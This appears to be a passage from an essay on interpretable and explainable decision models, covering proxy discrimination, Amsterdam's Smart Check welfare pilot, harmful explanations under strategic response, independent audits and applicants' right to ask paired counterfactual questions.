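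Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data in tables with meaningful entries, such as age or number of offences. In one of her projects, which predicted failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. She acknowledges that complex models have a large advantage in recognising images, although even these models can be partly interpretable. Her evidence therefore supports using a readable formula for grades and exam scores more strongly than using one to judge essays.

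Simple models also make false explanations easier to catch. In a weighted sum, a higher income moves every customer's score in the same direction. If a bank claims to use a weighted sum but tells some customers that they needed a higher income and others that they needed a lower one, at least one of those explanations must be wrong. Hinns and colleagues use a similar case to show why limits on a model's complexity can help auditors.

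The main obstacle to using interpretable models is commercial, since a company can hardly charge for each use of a model that consists of three published rules. Building a good simple model can also take more computation and expertise. Rudin considers banning complex models for certain important decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version of the ban, in which the organisation must prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, and predicts that this would nearly eliminate complex models from important decisions.

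### Proxies and simplification

Proxies can survive in readable models. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) presents a program that searches for them in weighted sums, one of the simplest kinds of model. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes a feature's capacity to act as a proxy from the model's use of it. Anyone can see the use in a readable model, such as a deduction of six points for three schools, but not the capacity, because the formula does not show who attends those schools. To make the proxy recognisable, the university would have to publish each school's ethnic make-up beside its weight.

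A deeper objection, from *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018), is that simplifying a model can itself create a reason to discriminate. Suppose a university's applicants with strong essays deserve 60 points and all others deserve 40, whatever their ethnicity. Half of majority applicants have strong essays, but only a quarter of minority applicants do, because their schools have less money. If the university simplifies its model by ignoring essays, its best estimate is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 points for a majority applicant and 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 45 for a minority applicant. Deducting points from minority applicants now makes the model more accurate, though it would have made the original model less accurate. Minority applicants with strong essays also lose the chance to show that they deserve 60 points.

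Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens whenever a model combines different applicants and gives them all their average score, if one group is disadvantaged in the way they define. They also prove that some more complex model would be more accurate overall and fairer to the disadvantaged group. The proof assumes that each applicant's true value is known, but a real university has to estimate it, and complex models can overfit limited data. A provider also might not choose the fairer complex model. The result is a good reason to count the essay, but it does little to justify hiding the formula.

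### A readable model in Amsterdam

In 2023, Amsterdam tried an interpretable model called Smart Check on real welfare applicants to select which applications to investigate. Its 15 features did not include gender or ethnicity. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an official Dutch description of the tool, said Smart Check would show which data had led to each result.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that this openness did not prevent bias. Among applicants who did not warrant an investigation, the original model flagged 44% of those without Dutch citizenship and 26% of those with it. The city gave some training cases more weight than others, which largely evened out its chosen measure, the share of each nationality group that the model wrongly flagged. But in the live pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-citizens, and 22% more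 likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city shelved the project.

The designers had known that features could act as proxies, but they learned of the new bias from the pilot's results, not by reading the model. The results are evidence about whether the decisions were fair, but nobody tested whether applicants understood the explanations or could use them to object.

A public description can also become misleading when nobody updates it. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use. But it still says that the model treats groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it omits what happened in the pilot.

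### Advice that leaves nobody worse off

Some explanations mislead people into wasting effort. Suppose our applicant is told that each essay point adds 0.3 to her score. She raises her essay mark from 55 to 74, expecting a total score of 50.2. But essay marks above 70 add nothing, so she gets only 49 and the university rejects her again.

Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study how to prevent this. They call a response harmful if its cost to the person exceeds the improvement in her score. If she relies on a simplified model f of the real model g, and x is her current file, f must satisfy the following condition for every altered file x′ that would really raise her score:

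f(x′) − f(x) ≤ g(x′) − g(x)

The simplified model must never predict a bigger improvement than the real model delivers. Otherwise, there will be some cost at which the change looks worthwhile but is not. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee that this condition holds.

An explainer can instead recommend a specific change and state the score it would bring, as counterfactual explanations do. A person can then weigh the real benefit against the burden on her and do nothing if the change is not worth it. In a simulation with 100 artificial people, LIME explanations left 95% of them worse off, while recommendations harmed nobody, even when the researchers generated them at random. The LIME figure comes from an artificial model with one feature and a sharply curved formula, so it is not an estimate of how often LIME misleads real people.

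The guarantee holds if people follow the recommendation exactly or do nothing, and if the provider does not change the model in the meantime. Vo and colleagues leave tests with real people to future research.

Even when the guarantee holds, it does not limit what the provider can hide. The explanation "With a grade average of 79 you would have been admitted" satisfies it but conceals the deduction for ethnicity. The guarantee also permits advice that serves a commercial interest. If a place is worth €10,000 to an applicant, following a recommendation to spend €8,000 on essay coaching leaves her €2,000 better off than doing nothing. The university does not have to mention that €3,000 of mathematics tutoring would also have worked.

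Vo and colleagues propose that providers choose recommendations to suit their own goals. In a simulation with German credit data, a lender that chose them this way predicted repayment more accurately than one that used standard counterfactuals. Predicting repayment is a legitimate aim, but providers could use the same technique for less legitimate ones.

### Leaving the explanation to someone else

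An independent explainer has less reason to protect the university. Goethals and colleagues call for mandatory audits in which bodies with no stake in the outcome check both the decisions and the explanations. Such a body needs funding and access to the model, and it is much less useful if the university can replace it with a more favorable one the next year.

An outsider may still depend heavily on the provider, as happened in Amsterdam. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, but acknowledges that the city could have supplied false numbers. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own results, including its split of the data into training and test sets. Recording the random seed would normally have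 prevented this.

Independent explainers can also make honest mistakes. The news organisation ProPublica, which had no stake in COMPAS, approximated the system with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin criticises this analysis, arguing that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If she is right, ProPublica named a sensitive influence that the model did not use directly, although the scores could still have differed between groups. An independent explainer who can run the model could settle this with a paired test.

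### The right to ask about a factor

An explainee could also choose the question herself. Our applicant might ask, "Would you have admitted me if my ethnicity had been different and everything else the same?" The university would have to run a paired test on her file and answer yes. The Court of Justice suggested that CK might learn how different data would have changed her result. This comes close, but it leaves open which data to change.

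The answer should include the scores before and after the deduction. For example, an applicant whose marks are worth 40 points might end up with 34. She would have failed either way, so a simple "no" would be true but would hide the six points she lost.

She also has to know what to ask, and she may not think to ask about her school if the model uses it as a proxy. Her questions can't reveal a payment from an essay-coaching company, because the payment influenced the letter and not the model's decision. If a language model made the decision, the university would have to run it many times on both versions of her file. Asking the model whether ethnicity mattered would only produce another written explanation.

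People may hesitate to ask questions that reveal private information. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a user to find the accepted file closest to her own in a provider's database without revealing her file to the provider. She can also secretly specify which features must stay the same. An applicant could require everything except ethnicity to match, although the database might not contain such a file.

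The university could lie about the result, but *ExpProof* suggests a remedy. Proving an answer would take two verified runs of the committed model, one for each version of the file, whereas the LIME explanations in the experiments required 300. Nobody seems to have built such a system for applicants. The closest evidence comes from the bail study, where six law students could question the model about race and only one of them trusted it.

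An applicant who could ask unlimited questions would eventually work out the model. If the model is a weighted sum and every answer includes the scores, she can find each weight by changing one feature at a time, so 20 features would take about 20 questions. A university that wants to keep its formula secret could reasonably limit each applicant to two or three questions, as long as the applicant chooses which factors to ask about.
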